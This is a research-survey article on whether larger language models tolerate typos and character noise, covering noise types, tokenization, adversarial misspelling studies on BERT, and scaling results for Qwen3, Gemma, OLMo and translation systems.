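# Whether larger language models tolerate typos and character noise better

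## How a typo reaches a language model, and what tolerating it means

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Researchers have tested typo tolerance in models with under 200 million to several hundred billion parameters.

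People make mistakes when they type text into language models. Someone who sees "recieve" in an email reads it as "receive", usually without noticing the error. A language model often does just as well, but sometimes one wrong letter turns a right answer into a wrong one. The standard tests of model ability mostly use clean text, so they don't measure how often this happens. It isn't settled whether larger models are less affected, partly because researchers use "larger", "typo rate" and "robust" in more than one sense.

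### The four edits and the typo rate

Character noise is any change to the letters of a text that leaves its intended meaning the same. Most of the noise that researchers add to test questions consists of four edits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, apply each of them to the same nonsense sentence:

| Edit | What the typist does | Result |
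|---|---|---|
| None | | Colorless green ideas smell furiously. |
| Deletion | misses a key | Coorless green ideas smell furiously. |
| Insertion | hits an extra key | Colorless greenm ideas smell furiously. |
| Replacement | hits the wrong key | Colorless green ideaa smell furiously. |
| Swap | types two adjacent letters in the wrong order | Colorless green ideas smell furioulsy. |

"Ideaa" is a plausible typo for "ideas", since A sits next to S on the keyboard. Replacing a letter with one of its neighbours on the keyboard is called keyboard noise. A cruder method is to pick the new character at random. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) includes both methods. In one condition, a letter can turn into any digit, letter or common punctuation mark, and in another it can only turn into a neighbour on a QWERTY keyboard.

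Zhao and colleagues' typo generator, MulTypo, imitates typists even more closely. It picks long words more often than short ones (in proportion to the square root of their length), puts errors towards the middle and end of a word, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. On average, judges of the English output found 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a generator that made the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard.

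The typo rate is the share of words that contain an alteration, so at 10 percent, a 60-word question has six misspelled words. A 10 percent rate does several times more damage when it applies to characters instead of words. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects between 5 and 30 percent of the words and alters one randomly chosen character in each. *How Perturbations Propagate* instead gives every character its own chance of changing. If that chance is 10 percent, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about 41 percent of five-letter words end up misspelled, as do about 65 percent of ten-letter words.

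Even when two studies report the same rate per word, they may not apply the same amount of noise. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion in turn to each selected word, so "world" can become "w0adl". Its mildest setting, 30 percent of eligible words, has no close equivalent in the Zhu experiments, where the same 30 percent would put only one error in each selected word.

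Tolerating typos is a sensible goal only while the text still contains what a reader would need. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses MulTypo at settings of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which it labels low, moderate and severe, and treats the severe setting as a stress test well beyond everyday typing. Zhao and colleagues keep their typo generator from altering numbers, whether in digits or in words, because a typo that turns one number into another changes the right answer. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a test suite developed largely at Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues had an AI judge check samples of the altered questions, and had three experts also check the riskier types. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, all the crucial information had survived.

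### From letters to tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of one. The model receives an identification number for each token, not its letters. The vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has 151,669 entries (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Such a vocabulary is usually built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters in English) and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokenization Falling Short* that this process is inherently sensitive to typos because the merges depend on exact spelling.

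The blog post *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* shows that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turns "happy" into a single token but "hapyp" into two, "hap" and "yp". Swapping two letters therefore replaces a familiar token with two different ones, which can't be reordered to spell "happy". This splitting of a misspelled word into more and rarer tokens is called fragmentation. Models can often still rebuild the word from its pieces and the sentence around it.

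### Kinds of model

Studies of typos have tested several model designs. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. It processes a whole passage at once and produces a numerical representation of every token, which it learned to do by filling in blanks. An encoder can't hold a conversation, so researchers get answers from it by fine-tuning it, meaning they train it further on labelled examples of a single task. GPT, Llama and Qwen models are decoders, which write text one token at a time and predict each token from the ones before it. In an encoder-decoder, such as Google's T5 or its multilingual version mT5, one half processes the input and the other half writes the output.

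Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested all of these designs using nine models, from a multilingual BERT with 179 million parameters to an mT5 with 13 billion. They fine-tuned each model for each task, so the nine models' results are comparable with one another but less comparable with those for chat models, which are usually given a question with a few worked examples or none.

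A decoder that has completed only its main training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Zhao and colleagues tested nine base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, which allows a direct comparison of the two stages. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3 users can switch this mode on or off within the same model.

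Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time.

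It isn't obvious whether the size of a mixture-of-experts model should be its total parameter count or its active count. In Zhuo and colleagues' mildest typo setting, with reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 48.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while the dense Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 45.9, 54.0 and 62.0 percent. The mixture-of-experts model looks fragile for its roughly 30 billion total parameters, since the dense 32-billion model did far better, but surprisingly sturdy for its roughly 3 billion active ones, since it scored higher than the dense 8-billion model.

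### What "larger" can mean

Most literally, a larger model is one with more parameters. People also call a model larger when it was trained on more text, and they often use "larger models" loosely to mean newer and better ones. These qualities usually increase together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they don't always. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor, Qwen2.5. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters performs about as well overall as the Qwen2.5 base model with 14 billion, and the one with 32 billion performs about as well as the older one with 72 billion. In each pair, the newer model was trained on more text but has roughly half the parameters. If it also handled typos better, plotting typo tolerance against parameter count for either pair would show tolerance falling with size.

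Comparisons across companies often have this problem. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, yet in the Zhuo experiment just described they scored 62.5 and 62.0 percent. Parameters beyond 32 billion may add nothing, or they may add a good deal and Alibaba's training text or methods made up the difference. We can't tell which from the two scores, because the models also differ in training text, tokenizer and later tuning. For commercial models, even the parameter count is missing. Romanou and colleagues give it for their Qwen and Llama models but list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only by name.

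Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, built by one developer with similar recipes, makes the effect of size easier to isolate. All the Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and went through the same stages of main training on the same text. But Alibaba trained the smaller ones partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a big one's outputs, while the flagship went through a longer sequence of tuning stages. A difference between the smallest and largest instruction-tuned Qwen3 models may therefore partly reflect these training differences as well as parameter count.

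### Measuring the loss

To measure tolerance, researchers run the same test twice, once on clean text and once with noise, and compare the share of items that the model gets right. They then report the loss in one of two ways:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − noisy accuracy

relative drop = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy

The absolute drop is the number of percentage points of accuracy a model loses to noise, and the relative drop is that loss as a percentage of its accuracy on clean questions. In a hypothetical example, a small model gets 40 percent of clean questions right and 34 percent of noisy ones, while a large model gets 90 percent and 81 percent. The small model loses 6 points and the large one 9, so the small model is more tolerant by the absolute drop. But 6 out of 40 is 15 percent and 9 out of 90 is 10 percent, so the large model is more tolerant by the relative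 drop.

Both formulas are valid. The absolute drop measures how many extra wrong answers typos cause per hundred questions, and the relative drop measures how much of a model's ability remains. Papers differ in which they use. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues subtract noisy accuracy from clean accuracy, and in essence so do Romanou and colleagues, who report the largest fall within each group of alterations. Zhao and colleagues divide by the clean score when they examine model size. Real pairs of models switch places depending on the formula, just as the invented ones do.

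A handful of tests recur throughout this literature:

- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words, which take several steps to solve and have a number as the answer.
- MGSM has problems of the same kind in a range of languages.
- MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.
- XNLI gives two sentences, in any of several languages, and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither.
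- BoolQ gives a short passage and a yes/no question about it.

Benchmarks differ in how much a model can score by guessing. Random guessing scores about 50% on BoolQ, 33% on XNLI and 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, but close to zero on GSM8K. A weak model that already scores near chance has little room to drop when typos are added, so a small drop on such a test doesn't show that it tolerates them.

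Researchers lean towards one of three views on how model size affects tolerance of typos. The first is that tolerance grows with size. Zhuo and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and concluded that the larger ones are consistently more robust. The second is that typos still reduce performance however large the model. Romanou and colleagues found losses of several points even in leading commercial systems, and write that the problem is "not fully mitigated by scale alone". The third is that training data matters more than parameter count. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that mT5 models held up better than some larger models, and suspected that the main reason was that mT5 had trained on far more text.

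## What BERT-era models did with misspelled text

BERT set records on a range of language tests when it came out, and by 2019 researchers were testing it on misspelled text. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an early experiment by Yang and Gao in which misspellings harmed BERT much more than adding or removing whole words did. Over the next two years, other groups reported accuracy drops of 20, 40 or even 80 points. Many of the largest drops came from typos that a program had chosen because they made the model fail. Random typos did much less damage, so comparisons between BERT and newer models need to separate the two kinds of result.

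### Typos chosen to do harm

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) fine-tuned BERT to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. BERT got 90.3 percent right, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A program then tried every permitted edit to a sentence, one at a time, until BERT's answer changed. It could alter only the inner letters of a word, and it skipped very common words and words of fewer than four letters. A sentence counted as wrong if any single letter swap produced a wrong answer.

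By that count, accuracy fell to 64.1 percent. It fell to 45.8 percent when the program could also drop, add or replace a letter, and to 24.6 percent with two edits per sentence. People checked 50 sentences that had fooled a model and found that 48 still had the same sentiment after the edits.

Adversarial training, which repeatedly adds examples the model currently gets wrong to its training set, raised accuracy under the swap attack only from 64.1 to 69.2 percent. A separate word recogniser, a small network that predicts the intended words and passes them to BERT, raised accuracy to 88.3 percent.

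A much weaker network that treated each word as a single unit scored only 79.2 percent on clean sentences, but it scored 58.6 percent under the attack that reduced BERT to 45.8 percent. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer effective options against the word-based network, which turns most misspellings into the same "unknown word" symbol. BERT's tokenizer turns different misspellings into different strings of tokens, giving the attacker more chances to find one that causes an error.

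In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) used the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to each token, to find the most informative word in an SST sentence, and put a typo there. One such typo lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9 to 69.0 percent. Accuracy was 86.1 percent when the typo was in a randomly chosen word and 91.7 percent when it was in the least informative word. Hitting a wrong key was the most damaging edit, and inserting an extra character was the least. The paper's explanation is that "applee" often splits into tokens much like those of "apple", while a slip such as "9wn" for "own" produces something very uncommon.

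Even when Sun and colleagues chose words at random, the typos probably weren't random. BERT's accuracy fell to 39.3 percent with ten typos per sentence, while ordinary noise should push a two-way classifier towards 50 percent, not well below it. The published algorithm tries each candidate typo in a word and stops when BERT's answer changes, so even the randomly chosen words presumably got typos selected to mislead BERT. Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler network on the typos they had picked against BERT. The simpler network lost about 6 points and BERT lost more than 20, which suggests that much of the harm came from tailoring the typos to BERT.

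*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one edit in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible variants. BERT's average accuracy on six tests was 86.2 percent with clean text. It fell to 6.6 percent when a program searched a tiny fraction of each text's possible variants for ones that BERT would get wrong.

### What random typos did

A worst-case test counts an item as right only if the model answers correctly under every misspelling the attacker tries, while a random test checks the answer under one misspelling drawn at random. Suppose a sentence has 200 possible edits, and each has a 1 percent chance of changing the model's answer. A random typo then lowers accuracy by about one point. An attacker who can try all 200 edits fails with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the same model loses about 87 points. Real edits to one sentence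 tend to succeed or fail together, which narrows the gap, but it can still be very large.

QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, and guessing scores about 50 percent. Results on it allow a fairly direct comparison of random typos with typos chosen to do harm. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *CharBERT*, made one random edit (a drop, an addition, a swap or a keyboard error) in every word of four or more letters, which altered 52 percent of the words. BERT's score fell from 90.7 to 63.4 percent. When Jones and colleagues searched for harmful edits, also with at most one per word, it fell from 88.6 to 0.7 percent. The rules differ in small ways, but most of the 63-point gap between the two final scores must come from choosing the typos.

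A score of 63.4 is still poor, but few people misspell half their words. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, measured error rates in collections of corrected writing. In English, they found errors, including grammar and punctuation mistakes, in about 5 percent of tokens for native-speaking students and 7 to 12 percent for learners. They also found that performance on several tasks fell roughly in proportion to the share of altered tokens. If the same held for QNLI, a 5 percent typo rate would lower BERT's score by a little under 3 points, though this is an extrapolation because Ma and colleagues tested only the heavy setting.

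Light random noise did modest damage in tests. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) put a single typo in one sentence of each pair in MultiNLI, an English test of the same kind as XNLI. The score of the large version of BERT fell from 86.0 to 79.5 percent. They also altered every word in the passages of SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Letter swaps lowered the same model's score from 82.5 to 33.8 percent, while misspellings collected from real people lowered it to 47.7. They suspect the real misspellings did less harm because BERT's training text already contained some of them.

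Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) reported the most alarming results for random typos in *Noisy Text Data*, which they presented as the average case, in contrast to Sun and colleagues' worst case. They replaced randomly chosen characters with keyboard neighbours in both the training and the test text. With 5 percent of characters replaced, enough to misspell about 23 percent of five-letter words, BERT's F1 score on IMDB film reviews fell from 0.93 to 0.79. At 10 percent, it fell to 0.62. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They blamed the tokenizer, which splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e".

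A follow-up a year later, with two of the same researchers, did not reproduce these sentiment figures. *Noisy Text Data* (Bagla, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used the same version of BERT, the same reviews and the same way of adding noise, but the score fell only from 0.938 to 0.914 at 5 percent noise, and to 0.882 at 10 percent. The paper doesn't explain why a 14-point loss had become a 2-point one. The two papers roughly agree on a test of sentence similarity, with losses of 14 and 12 points at 5 percent, so random typos could still do harm on some tasks.

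### Whether larger encoders coped better

BERT came in a base version with 110 million parameters and a large version with 340 million. The obvious test would be to give both the same random typos, but the main studies of the period each used only one size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested the large versions of BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and XLNet, along with ELMo, an older and smaller network that builds its representation of each word from letters. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but was trained on more text with an improved procedure, while XLNet learned by predicting words in varying orders. The table gives the average number of points each model lost when each test item had one change, across seven kinds of change that included common misspellings and altered capitals.

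| Test | ELMo (94 million parameters) | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 8.8 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Sentiment | 11.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Named entities | 10.2 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Question answering | 7.8 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 |

ELMo, the smallest model, lost the fewest points on every test. It also had the lowest scores on clean text, but its relative drop was still the smallest, at 10 percent on classifying questions by type against 17 to 18 percent for the others. Moradi and Samwald credit ELMo's letter-based input, so the result doesn't show that being small helped. *CharacterBERT* (2020) supports their explanation. Its model, a BERT with letter-based input, led an ordinary BERT on a medical test by less than one point on clean text and by about five when 40 percent of the words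 had typos.

Bagla and colleagues compared two sizes of one model, T5, on summarising US congressional bills. With a quarter of the characters replaced, T5-small lost 13.3 points from its score of 57.0 on clean text, and T5-base lost 10.8 from 60.8. The larger T5 lost less, but BART-base, an encoder-decoder smaller than T5-base, lost only 6.4.

Attacks that don't use typos produced similar results. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) replaced whole words to fool four sizes of BERT. Under attack, the smallest model, with two layers, got 11.8 percent of answers exactly right, and the largest, with 24 layers, got 14.3 percent. *EFSG* (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate sentences that would fool classifiers. BERT-large was usually harder to fool than BERT-base, but RoBERTa-base was harder to fool than BERT-large in almost every experiment.

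So size helped these models a little at best, and it mattered less than the form of the input or the pre-training recipe. But BERT-large has only about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so these results are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### What BERT lacked

BERT learned from a collection of books and English Wikipedia, which supplied about 2.5 billion words. Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much text. BERT's sources were also mostly edited, so they contained few of the misspellings common in forum posts and chat messages. Fine-tuning added few more, because it usually used a small set of clean examples, such as the 6,920 sentences used for SST.

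The best evidence that exposure to misspellings mattered comes from CharBERT. Ma and colleagues built it by adding 5 million parameters for processing letters to an ordinary BERT, and also trained it to restore misspelled words. It scored 80.1 percent on the misspelled version of QNLI, compared with BERT's 63.4. When they removed only the restoration task, the score dropped to 68.3, while accuracy on clean text barely changed. They also gave an ordinary BERT further adversarial pre-training on the same text, with no added parameters, and it reached 75.8, recovering 12 of the 27 points BERT had lost to typos. The training errors were much like the test errors, which inflates these results, but they still show a large gain in tolerance without a larger model.

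Differences in setup may explain why this seems to conflict with the 5-point gain that Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training. They added misspellings only during fine-tuning on one small task, and tested against an attacker who could search for errors the training had missed. Ma and colleagues trained on far more text and tested on random errors. In their tests, the word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues recommended raised BERT's score on misspelled QNLI to 76.1 percent but cut its accuracy on clean text from 90.7 to 84.0 percent, because it sometimes "corrected" words that were already right.

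### What later work kept and overturned

Later studies confirmed that typos do more harm as they accumulate. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos in up to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. All the models lost accuracy, but the larger ones lost less, which the encoder studies had given little reason to expect. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models lost less when they tested instruction-tuned models with a 10 percent typo rate. In Google's Gemma family, the relative drop was 9.9 percent for the small model and 3.7 percent for the large one.

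A few ordinary typos aren't enough to cripple a language model, and it was already doubtful that they could cripple BERT. The worst-case results are still valid measures of what a determined attacker could do, and researchers now run similar attacks on chat models. But those results are a poor baseline for measuring progress on everyday typing. Comparing BERT's 45.8 percent from 2019 with a modern model's score on random typos would show a huge improvement, but part of it would come from the easier test.

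## The case that tolerance grows with size

In nearly all comparisons within one model family, the larger model keeps a bigger share of its accuracy when the text contains typos. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing BERT with a current chatbot, since those two differ in many other ways.

### Unscrambling words

An early hint came from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked all eight models to restore words whose letters had been rotated, jumbled, reversed or separated with stray punctuation. Each prompt contained 100 solved examples before the new puzzle.

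Scores generally rose smoothly with model size. The largest model removed the stray characters correctly most of the time, and it solved 40.2 percent of the easier anagrams, 38.6 percent of the rotated words and 15.1 percent of the harder anagrams. No model could reverse a word. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, so the improvement can't come from extra data.

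Word puzzles are only loosely related to typos, though. The model is given a word alone, with no sentence to help, and has to spell out the answer. Scores also fell by half or more when the models were given one solved example instead of 100, and with none they could rarely solve any of the puzzles.

Chai and colleagues ran similar puzzles on Meta's Llama 3 four years later. The model with 70 billion parameters clearly beat the one with 8 billion on words of up to 12 letters. Both struggled with longer words, where the larger model kept a moderate lead. The same paper also tested models on ordinary benchmarks with heavy character noise and reports that every model lost accuracy "regardless of the parameter sizes". This is compatible with the puzzle results, because larger models can lose less accuracy than smaller ones even when all of them lose some.

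### Six sizes of Qwen3

Zhuo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they gave the same garbled problems to six dense Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, where guesses are rarely correct.

Their typos are far more severe than those in ordinary typing. The program selects 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the words with at least three letters and makes all four kinds of edit in each one. When it replaces a letter, it may use a lookalike character, such as "3" for "e", or a neighbouring key. These edits may make a short word unrecognisable. For example, "two" loses its middle letter before the program makes the other three edits.

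The program leaves digits alone but can change number words such as "half" or "three", so some of the altered problems are probably unsolvable. The four edits do much more damage together. When Zhuo and colleagues applied only one kind of edit to every eligible word, the accuracy of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by no more than 40 percent. All four together cut it to 1.1 percent.

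The table gives the results for the mildest setting, with reasoning mode off. The first six models are dense.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 30% of words altered (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.4 | 30.1 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 33.1 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7 | 54.0 | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 35 |
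| Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 billion active) | 94.1 | 48.2 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (22 billion active) | 94.8 | 50.3 | 47 |

Among the dense models, the relative drop halves between the smallest and the largest. The absolute drop follows size less consistently, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model loses about as many percentage points as the 14-billion one. Among the three largest dense models, though, both drops shrink with size. Their clean scores lie within 3 points of each other, but their scores on the garbled problems range from 45.9 to 62.0 percent, and the 32-billion model solves about a third more of these problems than the 8-billion one.

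The 4-billion model is an exception, losing slightly more than the 1.7-billion one. This may be because the smaller model's baseline is unstable. Its clean GSM8K score is 77.4 percent in this comparison but 85.3 percent elsewhere in the paper, while the two clean scores for each of the other five dense models differ by no more than 0.2 points. With the higher baseline, the 1.7-billion model's relative drop would be 65 percent and the reversal would disappear.

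With half the eligible words altered, the order stays the same, including the exception at 4 billion parameters. The relative drop is 89 percent for the smallest model and 57 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. With every eligible word altered, even the 32-billion-parameter model solves only 5.5 percent of the problems. So a larger model can recover more from damaged text, but only if enough of the text is intact.

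Differences in training don't account for the trend. All the Qwen3 models learned from the same text. Distillation might explain some of the difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter dense models, because Alibaba used it for all the dense models except the largest. But among the five distilled models, which go up to 14 billion parameters, the relative drop still shrinks from 71 to 43 percent.

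### Total or active parameters

The two mixture-of-experts models fit the trend much less well. Qwen3-235B-A22B has seven times as many total parameters as the dense 32-billion-parameter model, yet it lost 47 percent of its accuracy, while the dense model lost 35 percent. It also did worse than the dense 14-billion-parameter model.

Zhuo and colleagues write that larger Qwen3 models "consistently exhibit greater robustness". Their example in the text is that Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-30B-A3B on a test with invisible characters. The two models have nearly the same total size, but Qwen3-32B is dense, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters. The example is therefore better evidence that dense models or more active parameters help than that total size does.

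Perhaps tolerance depends on active parameters rather than total size. If so, a model that uses 22 billion parameters per token should fall between the dense 14- and 32-billion models, with a relative drop of about 39 percent. Its actual drop was 47 percent, which is clearly worse, though still closer to that estimate than to any based on total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its active parameters would predict. It held up slightly better than the dense 8-billion model despite having less than half as many active parameters, so the parameters it doesn't use on a given token evidently help.

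A common rule of thumb treats a mixture-of-experts model as equivalent to a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. This gives about 10 billion parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits its result well. For Qwen3-235B-A22B it gives about 72 billion, which doesn't fit at all, so the larger model is the anomaly.

The anomaly may be partly due to how the researchers ran the model. They ran most models on their own machines, but because of the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek, they used the developers' online services for those two and kept the default limits on answer length. The 235-billion-parameter model also did better in other settings. When the share of altered words rose from 30 to 50 percent, it lost 12 points while the dense 32-billion-parameter model lost 21, which left the two only 3 points apart. It beat the 32-billion-parameter model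 on problems with shuffled letters. These results make its score in the mildest typo setting look unusually low, but the researchers don't identify a cause in the paper.

GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Chance could easily explain the 235-billion-parameter model's 2-point lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not its 12-point deficit against the dense 32-billion-parameter model.

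Mixture-of-experts models do not always do badly. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, lost only 28 percent with its reasoning mode off, less than any Qwen3 model in the table. The dense Llama-3.1-70B lost 33 percent. Both results fit the view that size helps, but they are weaker evidence than the Qwen3 series because the model families were trained differently. Zhuo and colleagues also wrote the instructions in Chinese for Qwen and DeepSeek but in English for Llama.

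### Lighter typos

Few people type anything as garbled as Zhuo and colleagues' problems, so the trend would matter less if it held only for problems like those. Zhao and colleagues tested more plausible typos in 12 languages, including English, French, Armenian and Tamil. They used 18 models, made up of base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 in three sizes each. OLMo 2 was trained mainly on English text.

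The tests covered XNLI, MGSM, a multilingual version of MMLU, the reading-comprehension test Belebele, and translation. Each prompt began with three worked examples. The typos went into the questions and the examples, but not the instructions or the examples' answers. The table gives the relative drop in the instruction-tuned models' average scores at a typo rate of 10 percent.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
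|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

In Gemma and OLMo, the large model loses less than half as much of its score as the small one. The Gemma result could reflect training data as well as size, because Google trained the 12-billion-parameter model on about six times as much text as the 1-billion-parameter one. The OLMo models are a cleaner comparison because the amounts of text they were trained on were much closer.

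The Qwen3 models show no overall gain in tolerance with size. The three models cover the narrowest range, with the largest less than five times the size of the smallest, so a trend has less room to show. The 4-billion model is the weak one, as it was on the garbled GSM8K problems. The two studies used different typos and mostly different tests, so a coincidence is less likely, and Qwen3-4B may be worse with typos than its size would suggest. It averages about 48.5 on clean text, close to the 8-billion model's 50.0, but typos lower its score noticeably more.

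The paper's introduction states that size "does not guarantee robustness", and its conclusion is similarly doubtful, but its results section reports "mild gains in robustness" for larger models. Both descriptions are accurate, since every model lost some performance and one of the three families showed no overall improvement. But someone who read only the introduction could miss that the relative drop more than halved in the other two families.

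Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the pattern depended on easy questions. They gave the three Qwen3 models 60 much harder problems, in five languages, from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The larger models tolerated the typos better, but still lost accuracy at high typo rates, especially in Bengali and Russian. With only 60 problems per language, each problem is worth 1.7 points, so small differences between the models mean little.

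A French benchmark extends the comparison to larger models. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, made three kinds of change to questions from seven tasks. They replaced letters with neighbours on a French keyboard or removed accents, in about 10 percent of words, or dropped apostrophes in about 5 percent. Averaged over the three kinds, the loss shrank with every step up in size:

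| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8, 14, 32 billion) | 1.79 points | 1.31 points | 0.68 points |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27 billion) | 1.34 points | 1.16 points | 0.62 points |

The larger models also scored higher on clean text, so their losses are also smaller as a share of their clean scores. But the losses are so small that only those of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were statistically significant in the paper's test. A loss of 0.68 points is about 23 questions out of 3,360. Keyboard typos alone lowered scores by more than the average loss, by between 0.9 and 4.0 points depending on the model.

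Yu and colleagues also scored each model on how much probability it gave to the correct answer. In the Gemma family, typos changed fewer of the larger models' answers but worsened their probability scores more than those of the smaller models. This matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it.

The trend appears in small specialised models too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models built to choose between options, using typos at a rate of 20 percent of characters. The typos changed 16.0 percent of choices for Tev1-0.8B and 8.0 percent for the larger Tev1-4B. Output format also mattered. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size as Tev1-4B, changed 10.7 percent of its choices when it answered with a single token and 14.9 percent when it answered in a structured data format.

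*LANTERN* (2026), however, tested models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families and reports no clear correlation between size and robustness. It suggests that the quality of the training data matters more. Differences in training between families can hide an effect of size, so this result doesn't contradict the trend within families. It does suggest that size alone is a poor predictor of how well a model will handle typos.

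### Tolerance and general skill

Larger models are better at most tasks, so they might tolerate typos better only because they are more skilled. If a model can barely solve a problem, any typo may make it answer wrongly. If that were the whole explanation, models that score equally on clean text should lose about the same amount of accuracy to typos.

Translation systems are a good test because small specialised ones can nearly match large general ones on clean text. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares four kinds of system. OPUS models have 74 to 235 million parameters and translate a single language pair. NLLB, from Meta, has 3.3 billion parameters and handles about 200 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general chat model whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

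Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings. From English to French, the scores on clean text were almost level, ranging from 87.7 for OPUS to 88.8 for GPT-3.5. They then swapped two adjacent letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word had a swap: 71 for OPUS, 22 for NLLB, 19 for Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5. At a typo rate of 10 percent, OPUS would lose about 7 points and GPT-3.5 less than half a point, a gap that the small difference in their clean scores doesn't explain.

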